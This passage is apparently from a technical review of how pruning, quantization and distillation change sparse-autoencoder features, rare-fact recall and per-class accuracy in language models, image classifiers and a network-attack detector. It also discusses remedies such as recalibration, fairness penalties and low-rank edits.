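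Rare features are harder to match between autoencoders trained with different seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, each with a different seed and a billion tokens. Features that almost never reappeared in the other autoencoders were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and those that nearly always reappeared were active on 0.44%. Paulo and Belrose found a more mixed pattern, but the rarest features still tended to appear in only one autoencoder. If rare features matched well between an intact and a pruned model simply because they were more robust, it would be odd for them to match so badly between two autoencoders trained on the same model.

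Borobia and colleagues trained three to five dictionaries for each condition, so one could check this without new training by matching an intact dictionary from one seed with a pruned dictionary from another. If the advantage of rare features disappears, the shared start produced it. The advantage might not disappear entirely, since the training program replaced features that had stopped responding, and those would have lost their original starting points.

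This problem affects the comparison between pruning methods less, because a shared start would help both. On Llama at 50% sparsity, 71% of all features survived Wanda and 51% survived magnitude pruning. Even here, a missing match doesn't prove that the model lost anything. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features which failed to reappear lay in much the same region of the activations each time, but the autoencoders had divided that region up differently.

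### One autoencoder for both models

Duan avoided the matching problem by applying the same autoencoder to the intact and compressed models, on the same tokens. This gives two lists of strengths for each feature, one from each model. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation between the lists was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B with plain rounding.

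| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of the features degraded. The improvement is hard to interpret because the intact model's perplexity was 459, far too high for a model that works properly. Duan measured this on text split into blocks of 256 tokens. With longer passages, the intact model's perplexity was 46, and the 7-bit and 6-bit versions both had lower perplexity than that. The improvement is therefore repeatable, but it may be specific to this model and test. Either way, perplexity and features can change by very different amounts.

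The percentages also depend on where in the model the autoencoder is. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, 62.4% of features survived 6-bit rounding at layer 4, compared with 99.95% at layer 2. At 5 bits, the figures were 38% and 95%. Rounding errors build up as activations pass through more layers, so the finding that half the features survive at 6 bits describes one layer of one model.

It is also unclear whether degraded features do any harm. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a simple classifier used a model's internal states to identify whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits, with almost perfect accuracy in the early and middle layers. A classifier given only the generated text did no better than chance. Rounding can evidently change a model's internal states in a consistent way without obviously affecting its output.

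### Strong features and weak ones

The best single predictor of survival was a feature's peak activation, the greatest strength it reached in the intact model. At 6 bits, 5% of Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. For Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%. Common features failed more often than rare ones in both models, and rarity still didn't make a feature more fragile when Duan controlled for strength.

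A simple calculation shows why frequency might not matter. Suppose that a feature is usually silent, has strength a when active, and that rounding adds an error with standard deviation n, but only on tokens where the feature is active. Then:

correlation ≈ a / √(a² + n²)

A feature survives if its strength is at least about twice the error, however rare it is, because the share of tokens on which it is active cancels out.

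However, peak activation may matter partly because survival is measured by correlation, which a few large values can dominate. Suppose a feature has a strength of 50 on ten of 500,000 tokens, 1 on another 990, and 0 on the rest. If the compressed model keeps the ten strong activations and loses all the others, the correlation is still about 0.98. The feature counts as surviving even though it no longer activates on 99% of the tokens where it used to.

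Duan also pruned both models by magnitude until their perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit versions, which took about 16–18% sparsity. The features that failed to survive were largely the same. Of the features that failed under either method, 86% failed under both in Pythia and 79% in Gemma, compared with about 24% and 37% if failures under the two methods were independent. This resembles Wang and Bagci's finding that the same facts tend to be fragile under different kinds of damage, though some of the agreement here may again reflect how the correlation treats strong and weak features.

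### How rare were the rare features?

Duan included only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the intact model, which is roughly how often the word "people" occurs in English. The cut-off removed 56% of the features in the Gemma dictionary and 83% of those in the Pythia dictionary. Some of the removed features may never have been active, but the rest are the rare features that matter most for this question.

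There is a practical reason for a cut-off, since a correlation based on a handful of activations would be very noisy. But the excluded features may also behave differently. Suppose that rounding makes a feature active, at its usual strength, on a share q of tokens where it should be silent. If f is the share where it should be active:

correlation ≈ √( f / (f + q) )

With q at 0.1%, a feature that should activate on 1% of tokens has a correlation of 0.95 and survives. The correlation falls to 0.71 for a feature that should activate on 0.1% of tokens, and to 0.30 for one at 0.01%. False activations would therefore damage rare features most, especially those below the cut-off.

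Borobia and colleagues set no such cut-off, but their small text sample had a similar effect. With 64 features active at a time, the average feature in their Gemma 3 dictionary was active on 0.7% of tokens. Most of the rare words that Singh and colleagues tested probably don't occur even once in their 1.5 million tokens. An autoencoder can't learn a separate feature for a word it has never encountered, so its "rare" features must represent much more common things.

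A rarely active feature may not represent a rare fact. Many of the infrequent features that did not reappear in the dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Neither of the two compression studies sorted features by what they represent, so even a sound result about rare features might be weak evidence about whether compression loses knowledge of obscure people or places.

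### When a direction survives and the behaviour fails

Borobia and colleagues tested whether the features that survive compression are the more important ones, in which case losing the others might not matter. They silenced features one at a time and compared the 100 that had kept their directions best with the 100 that had kept them worst. The effect on the models' predictions was almost the same for both groups, at 0.695 and 0.696 in the intact Gemma 3 model, and differed by no more than 1.2% in any model.

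This test probably couldn't have found a difference. Borobia and colleagues silenced a feature by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus that feature, and then compared the predictions with those of the untouched model. Every measurement therefore included the reconstruction error, and the reconstruction left more than a third of the variation in the activations unexplained. Removing one feature out of 9,216, inactive on most tokens, could hardly add much to that error. Gerasimov and colleagues compared groups of features and did find a difference. Silencing features that reappeared across seeds hurt GPT-2's predictions much more than silencing four times as many features that didn't.

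Even a feature that does survive may no longer help the model produce the right answer. A direction counts as surviving if its similarity to the original is 0.7, but if later layers still use the original direction, they receive only 70% of the signal. Suppose the intact signal gave the right answer a score of 5, and the best wrong answer scores 4. The right answer now scores 3.5, so the model gets the question wrong. A feature can also keep its exact direction but become active on the wrong tokens, or the later weights that turn it into an answer may be gone.

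An autoencoder can likewise reconstruct the activations of a model that no longer works. In an extreme case, pruning Gemma 3 to 50% sparsity with Wanda raised its perplexity to 34,020, but an official autoencoder for the intact model left only 2.4% of the variation in the pruned model's activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* also reports that an intact model's autoencoder works only slightly worse on a compressed model than a newly trained one does. Reusing the autoencoder can avoid retraining, but the result isn't evidence that the compressed model has kept its abilities.

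Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested whether features keep their expected effects after pruning by silencing those linked to one category and checking whether this impaired recognition of that category alone. After magnitude pruning removed half of Gemma 2 2B's weights, this targeted effect shrank by 71%. The two scores for how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions fell by only about 2%, although the share of variation it explained fell more, from 88% to 79%. After pruning with Wanda, the targeted effect shrank by 27%, while one of the two prediction scores didn't change. They didn't separate rare features from common ones, so it's unknown which lost their effects first.

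A feature may also support only some uses of a piece of knowledge. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes a French-specific feature in Gemma 3. Silencing it stopped the model from writing French, but the model could still understand the language. The small quantized models that could use a rare word but not define it show a similar split, though nobody has traced it to particular features.

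A quantized model can give a wrong answer while still holding the correct information internally. In *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), simple classifiers could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly from the upper layers of quantized models, even when the prompt told the models to answer falsely. Those wrong answers came from the prompt, not the loss of precision. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It tracks the right answers to factual questions through the layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. When 4-bit versions got a question wrong, the right answer still began to emerge in the middle and late layers, but more weakly than in the original model, and noise then overtook it. In 2-bit versions, the right answer never emerged.

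## Is the loss inherent, or can it be avoided or undone?

Uneven losses may come partly from the network's smaller size, but they also depend a great deal on how it is compressed. With fewer weights, a network may be unable to do everything it did before, and may fail first on difficult or rare cases. Some evidence supports this explanation. Heavy pruning widened the gaps between classes more in small networks than in large ones, and Jin and colleagues saw the same harm in unpruned narrow networks. The clearest example of the compression method's effect comes from Biswas, who removed 80% of a small network's weights in different ways and damaged anywhere from none to half of its classes.

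### A first layer with 192 weights

Biswas worked with detectors for small internet-connected devices. The detectors classify network traffic as harmless or as one of 33 kinds of attack. The main one has about 29,000 prunable weights, but only 192 are in its first layer, which has 64 filters of three weights each. Uniform pruning, a common method, removes the same share of weights from every layer, so at 80% sparsity the first layer keeps 38.

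A filter that loses all three weights passes nothing on. If the survivors are scattered more or less at random, the share of filters that keep at least one weight is:

share still connected = 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

In the experiment, about 35 of the 64 filters stayed connected, and most of these had only one weight left. Later layers received information about the traffic only through the connected filters.

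After pruning and retraining, overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%. The damage looks worse in macro-F1, which counts every class equally. A class's F1 score combines its recall (R, the share of its items that the detector labels correctly) with its precision (P, the share of items given that label that belong to the class):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1, the average F1 score over the classes, fell by half, from 0.542 to 0.271. Seventeen classes lost at least 10 points of recall in three or more of the five networks. The detector also flagged 56% of harmless traffic as an attack, up from 29%. Yet one pruned network's F1 score for telling attacks from harmless traffic rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972, so that score alone would have suggested that pruning had improved the detector.

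The table compares different ways of reaching about 80% sparsity.

| Recipe | First-layer weights left | Macro-F1 lost | Classes damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of every layer | 38 | 0.271 | 17 |
| Same share of every layer, removed gradually | 38 | 0.165 | 8 |
| First layer left intact | 192 | 0.013 | 2 |
| One size threshold for the whole network | 136 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Same share of every layer, then recalibration | 38 | 0.039 | 1 |

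Leaving the first layer unpruned keeps only 154 more weights and prevents about 95% of the loss. Recall on one botnet attack fell by 82 points with uniform pruning, but by less than 2 with the first layer intact. Pruning with a single threshold for the whole network works about as well without keeping any extra weights, because it happens to leave most of the first layer in place.

A shortage of weights can't explain the collapse. Biswas pruned a second type of network to 5,145 weights, fewer than the 5,823 left in the main detector, and it lost only 0.013. When Biswas then cut its input layer to 38 weights, the network lost 0.323 and 18 of its classes were damaged.

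Some loss remains even with the first layer intact. The two classes still affected are both flood attacks that closely resemble other flood attacks, so the remaining loss seems to depend on how easily the network confuses two classes. This remaining loss was larger on a second dataset, where sparing the first layer reduced the total from 0.256 to 0.065, about 75%. The networks there were less accurate and less consistent to begin with.

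Biswas reports the losses class by class but doesn't relate them to how common each class is, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of rarity. Removing 95% of the first layer made the detector nearly useless but lowered recall on one type of web attack by only 1.6 points, presumably because that recall was already close to zero. Better pruning can't restore the ability to recognize a class if the original network never learned it.

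The first-layer problem also can't explain most of the results on photographs. The first layers of large image classifiers have thousands of weights, and as Biswas notes, standard pruning programs don't prune them. But how a network is trained and pruned may matter for photographs too. Iofinova and colleagues attributed their face classifiers' success in keeping their accuracy to longer training and a pruning threshold set across the whole network.

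### Retraining and recalibration

The oldest remedy is to retrain the remaining weights. This often restores average accuracy, but it minimizes the average training loss, so it can neglect rare inputs for the same reason that pruning does. Biswas retrained every pruned detector for eight passes through the data, and the uniformly pruned ones still collapsed. The wider gaps that Good and colleagues found also appeared despite retraining. Removing weights gradually, with training between removals, cut the loss in Biswas's detector by about 40%.

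Recalibration was much more effective. The detector contains normalization layers, which rescale each channel of numbers that passes through:

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are running estimates of the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are learned during training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After pruning and retraining, the stored means of a few channels were wrong by up to 0.77 standard deviations. Biswas ran about 800,000 unlabelled training records through the network to re-estimate the means and variances, without changing any weights. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.271 to 0.502, and the score of the worst of the five networks rose from 0.009 to 0.519.

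Most of what the detector had learned was therefore still in its weights. But recalibration recovered only 38% of the loss on the second dataset, and it made no difference to networks whose first layer had been left uncompressed. It also works only on networks with normalization layers that store such averages, which most large language models don't have.

### Training for smaller gaps

Tran and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps directly. Their theory links uneven damage to differences in the groups' gradients and curvature, but calculating these at every training step is very slow. They instead required each group's average loss Jₐ to equal the overall loss J, since both quantities tend to be similar when the losses are. In simplified form, training minimizes:

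J + Σ λₐ · |Jₐ − J|

The weights λₐ set the penalty for each group's gap, and the training program adjusts them as it runs. The table shows Tran and colleagues' results from applying the penalty to pruned networks that predicted ethnicity from face photographs. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the age groups.

| Weights pruned | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty |
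|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 17.9 points | 17.2 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 18.6 points | 16.1 points |
| 70% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 15.2 points | 16.3 points |
| 90% | 55.9% | 47.2% | 13.4 points | 5.0 points |

At 90% sparsity, the penalty cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by more than half, to 5 points, but it also lowered average accuracy by 8.7 points, from 55.9% to 47.2%. Much of the reduction in the gap came from making the best group worse. That group's accuracy must have fallen from at least 55.9%, the average without the penalty, to at most 52.2%, which is 5 points above the average with it. By the same reasoning, the worst group gained at most 4.7 points and may have gained nothing.

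Applying the penalty both before and after pruning gave a better trade-off at 50% sparsity, where the gap fell to 14.4 points and average accuracy fell by only 0.4. Tran and colleagues also report little or no loss of accuracy for larger networks. But the method needs group labels for the training data, so it can't protect a group that hasn't been labeled.

Good and colleagues changed the rule for choosing weights instead. Some pruning methods, like SNIP, score each weight by |w × ∂L/∂w|. But the training loss L often includes the weight-decay penalty, so the score partly reflects that penalty and not the network's performance. Their method, undecayed pruning, takes the penalty out again:

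score = |λ·w² − w × ∂L/∂w|

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay. If training has reached a minimum, the slope ∂L/∂w is zero and only λ·w² is left, which ranks the weights by size, as magnitude pruning does. In practice training stops somewhat short of a minimum, so the two methods differ slightly. On CIFAR-10, undecayed pruning widened the class gaps less than magnitude pruning did, especially in larger networks and at high sparsity. Its average accuracy was lower in only 3 of 20 comparisons, and the differences were slight. Good and colleagues call this a "minor improvement". They tested it only on classes of equal size, so it's unclear how much it would help rare ones.

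*A Fair Loss Function for Network Pruning* (2022) describes *FairPrune* (2022) as removing weights to make the network fairer rather than to shrink it.

### Learning from the intact network

Distillation trains a compressed network to match the intact network's probabilities as well as the correct labels:

loss = (1 − a) · error on the labels + a · difference from the intact network

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A label gives only the right class, whereas an intact network might give a photograph 70% for lynx, 25% for house cat and almost nothing for truck. The compressed network can therefore learn something about lynxes from photographs of cats, which could help if it has few of lynxes. *Simon Says* (Blakeney, Huish and colleagues, 2021) proposed distillation to reduce the bias that pruning causes.

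Distillation can also change accuracy unevenly. *What's Left After Distillation?* reports significant changes in accuracy for as many as 41% of classes, even in image collections where all classes are equally common. This study used distillation to train small networks from large ones, so it doesn't directly test distillation as a repair for pruning. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021), distilled versions of BERT lost more accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text than on ordinary test data. The intact network's probabilities are useful only for the kinds of input in the training set.

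### Choosing a milder method

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to quantize the network instead of pruning it. Storing 32-bit weights at 8 bits saves 75% of the memory. To save as much, pruning would have to remove at least 75% of the weights, and in practice more, because the file must also record the positions of the remaining weights. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet tests, 8-bit quantization shifted accuracy on fewer than half as many classes as pruning only 70% of the weights, and gave higher average accuracy.

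Biswas found no loss of macro-F1 when storing the detector at 16 bits, or when storing just its last layer, which has only about 15% of the weights, at 8 bits. But quantizing to fewer bits can cause forgetting, as it did in the small models that forgot rare words at 2.6 bits.

For methods that use calibration data, a more varied sample can reduce the loss with little downside. In Chimoto and colleagues' tests, calibrating GPTQ on text in ten languages more than halved its damage to Hausa performance without harming English. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) keeps the weights that matter for a chosen task at higher precision and quantizes the rest, according to Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues' *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). Someone could presumably choose a rare group of inputs as the task, but would have to know in advance which group needed protection.

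### Is the knowledge gone or only harder to reach?

A compressed model that gives a wrong answer may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact but fail to retrieve it. In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) call these possibilities "forgotten" and "displaced". They tried to distinguish the two by comparing two kinds of repair.

The first, LoRA, trains small additional matrices that change the effect of the model's weights, so it could restore lost knowledge. The second trains a prompt, a short sequence of artificial tokens placed before every question, and does not change the weights. A prompt of 100 tokens has little room for thousands of facts, so if it improves the model's recall of many facts, most of them were probably still in the weights. Hoang and colleagues also developed a version with two trained prompts, in which the model uses whichever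 prompt gets more attention from the words of the question.

They compressed two models with about 7 billion weights, trained each repair on about 41 million tokens of general text, and tested the models on nine tasks. These are the average accuracies for the 7-billion-weight Llama.

| Repair | 3-bit GPTQ, all tasks | 3-bit GPTQ, knowledge tasks | 50% SparseGPT, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.55% | 50.55% | 57.23% |
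| Best LoRA | 58.06% | 50.75% | 57.63% |
| Two prompts | 58.79% | 52.18% | 57.53% |

Prompts helped the quantized model more than LoRA did, especially on factual questions. On trivia questions, for example, accuracy rose from 33.0% to 36.4%. Hoang and colleagues conclude that compression mostly displaces knowledge. That is a strong conclusion to draw from average gains of about one point, and in the pruned model LoRA did slightly better than prompts.

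The comparison has other weaknesses. General text would rarely mention the facts the model had lost, so LoRA was unlikely to restore them. A trained prompt might also improve an intact model, for instance by clarifying what kind of answer is expected, but Hoang and colleagues don't report whether it does. They also don't separate common facts from rare ones.

Jaiswal and colleagues found that compressed models did quite well when the prompt supplied the relevant knowledge. This shows that the models could still use a fact given in the prompt, but not whether they still had it stored.

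Later evidence suggests that the answer depends on how severe the damage is. Besides recalibrating the detector, Biswas trained simple classifiers on the activations just before its last layer. These classifiers could identify the collapsed classes almost as well in the pruned detector as in the intact one. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* found that in language models, traces of the right answer survived at 4 bits but not at 2. Mild compression may therefore leave many facts recoverable, while severe compression seems to destroy them. Researchers could test whether this is equally true of rare facts by training the same prompts on intact and compressed models and comparing the gains on common and rare facts that the intact model knew.

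### When removing parts of the weights improves recall

Removing parts of a model can even improve its answers about rare facts. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, call their method LASER. It starts by writing a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃·u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one pattern in the input (v) and produces one pattern in the output (u), with a strength σ. LASER deletes the weaker components, often more than 90% of the total, but usually in only one or a few matrices.

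Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, on short factual questions, such as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Editing a single matrix raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% without further training. The gains were largest for facts whose subject and answer appeared together least often in GPT-J's training text, which is public.

To find out why, they looked at questions that only the edited model got right. The original model often answered these with a common word such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the weaker components, the model tended to give a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the weaker components conflict with the stronger ones, which leads the model to answer with a common word.

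Suppose the strong components give "French" a score of 3 and "the" a score of 2, while the weak ones add 0.5 to "French", 2 to "the" and 2 to "German". The totals are 3.5 for "French", 4 for "the" and 2 for "German", so the model outputs "the". Without the weak components, "French" has the highest score. If the fact were common, the strong components might give "French" a score of 6, and the model would output "French" with or without the weak ones. Deleting the weak components would therefore help most with facts that the model has learned only weakly.

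Part of the gain may reflect wording rather than knowledge. A model may continue a sentence with "the" even if it has stored the answer, and any edit that makes "the" less likely could improve its score. But when Sharma and colleagues related accuracy to frequency, they counted an answer as right if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens. Suppressing one or two common words would change that measure much less, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

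The gains also depended on searching for the best matrix and the best amount to delete, which Sharma and colleagues did on one part of the questions before measuring accuracy on the rest. Deleting components from early layers generally did harm. The improvement was only 2 points for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. GPT-J's perplexity on its training text rose from 4.8 to 5.0. Merullo and colleagues made a related edit without searching for the version that best preserved facts, and it did the most harm to rarer kinds of fact. LASER is good evidence that deleting components can help with rare facts, but there is no reason to expect this from ordinary compression.

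### Do larger models have more slack?

If uneven loss comes from a shortage of capacity, larger models should withstand compression better, and they generally do. Most models with at least 3 billion weights kept nearly all their definitions of rare words at a precision that ruined many smaller models. But Gupta and colleagues found that larger models are worse at compensating for a given amount of internal damage.

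They tested six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". A small set of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another, find the right name and raise its score. Gupta and colleagues damaged these heads and compared two quantities:

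share of damage that reaches the output = H / D

D is how much the damaged heads' own contribution to Mary's lead over John fell, and H is how much the lead itself fell. If H is smaller than D, other parts of the model have made up for part of the heads' lost contribution.

| Model | H/D after silencing heads (D = 0.5) | H/D after 4-bit quantization of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights | About −0.1 | 0.55 |
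| 12 billion weights | About 0.76 | 0.91 |

The smallest model compensated so well for silenced heads that Mary's lead grew slightly. This is partly because other heads in it normally reduce the score of the name the model is about to give. When the damaged heads favour "Mary" less strongly, these other heads also reduce her score less. They normally subtract about 1.1 from Mary's lead in the smallest model but only about 0.2 in the largest, so they can restore much less of the lead there. Other heads and layers also compensated less in the larger models.

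This doesn't mean that compressing a whole model does more harm if the model is larger. Gupta and colleagues chose the damage so that D would be similar in each model, whereas the same 4-bit method may cause less damage in a large model. They also quantized only the selected heads, leaving the rest of the network at full precision. The loss was small compared with Mary's original lead, which was about 4.3 in both the smallest and largest models, so it would rarely have changed the answer. When they pruned half of the heads at random, compensation didn't decline steadily with size.

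Finding a name in the same sentence is also very different from remembering a rare fact. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method that is safe for a small model will be safe for a larger one. A large model may lose little on average but do badly at one ability if compression damages the few attention heads that support it.
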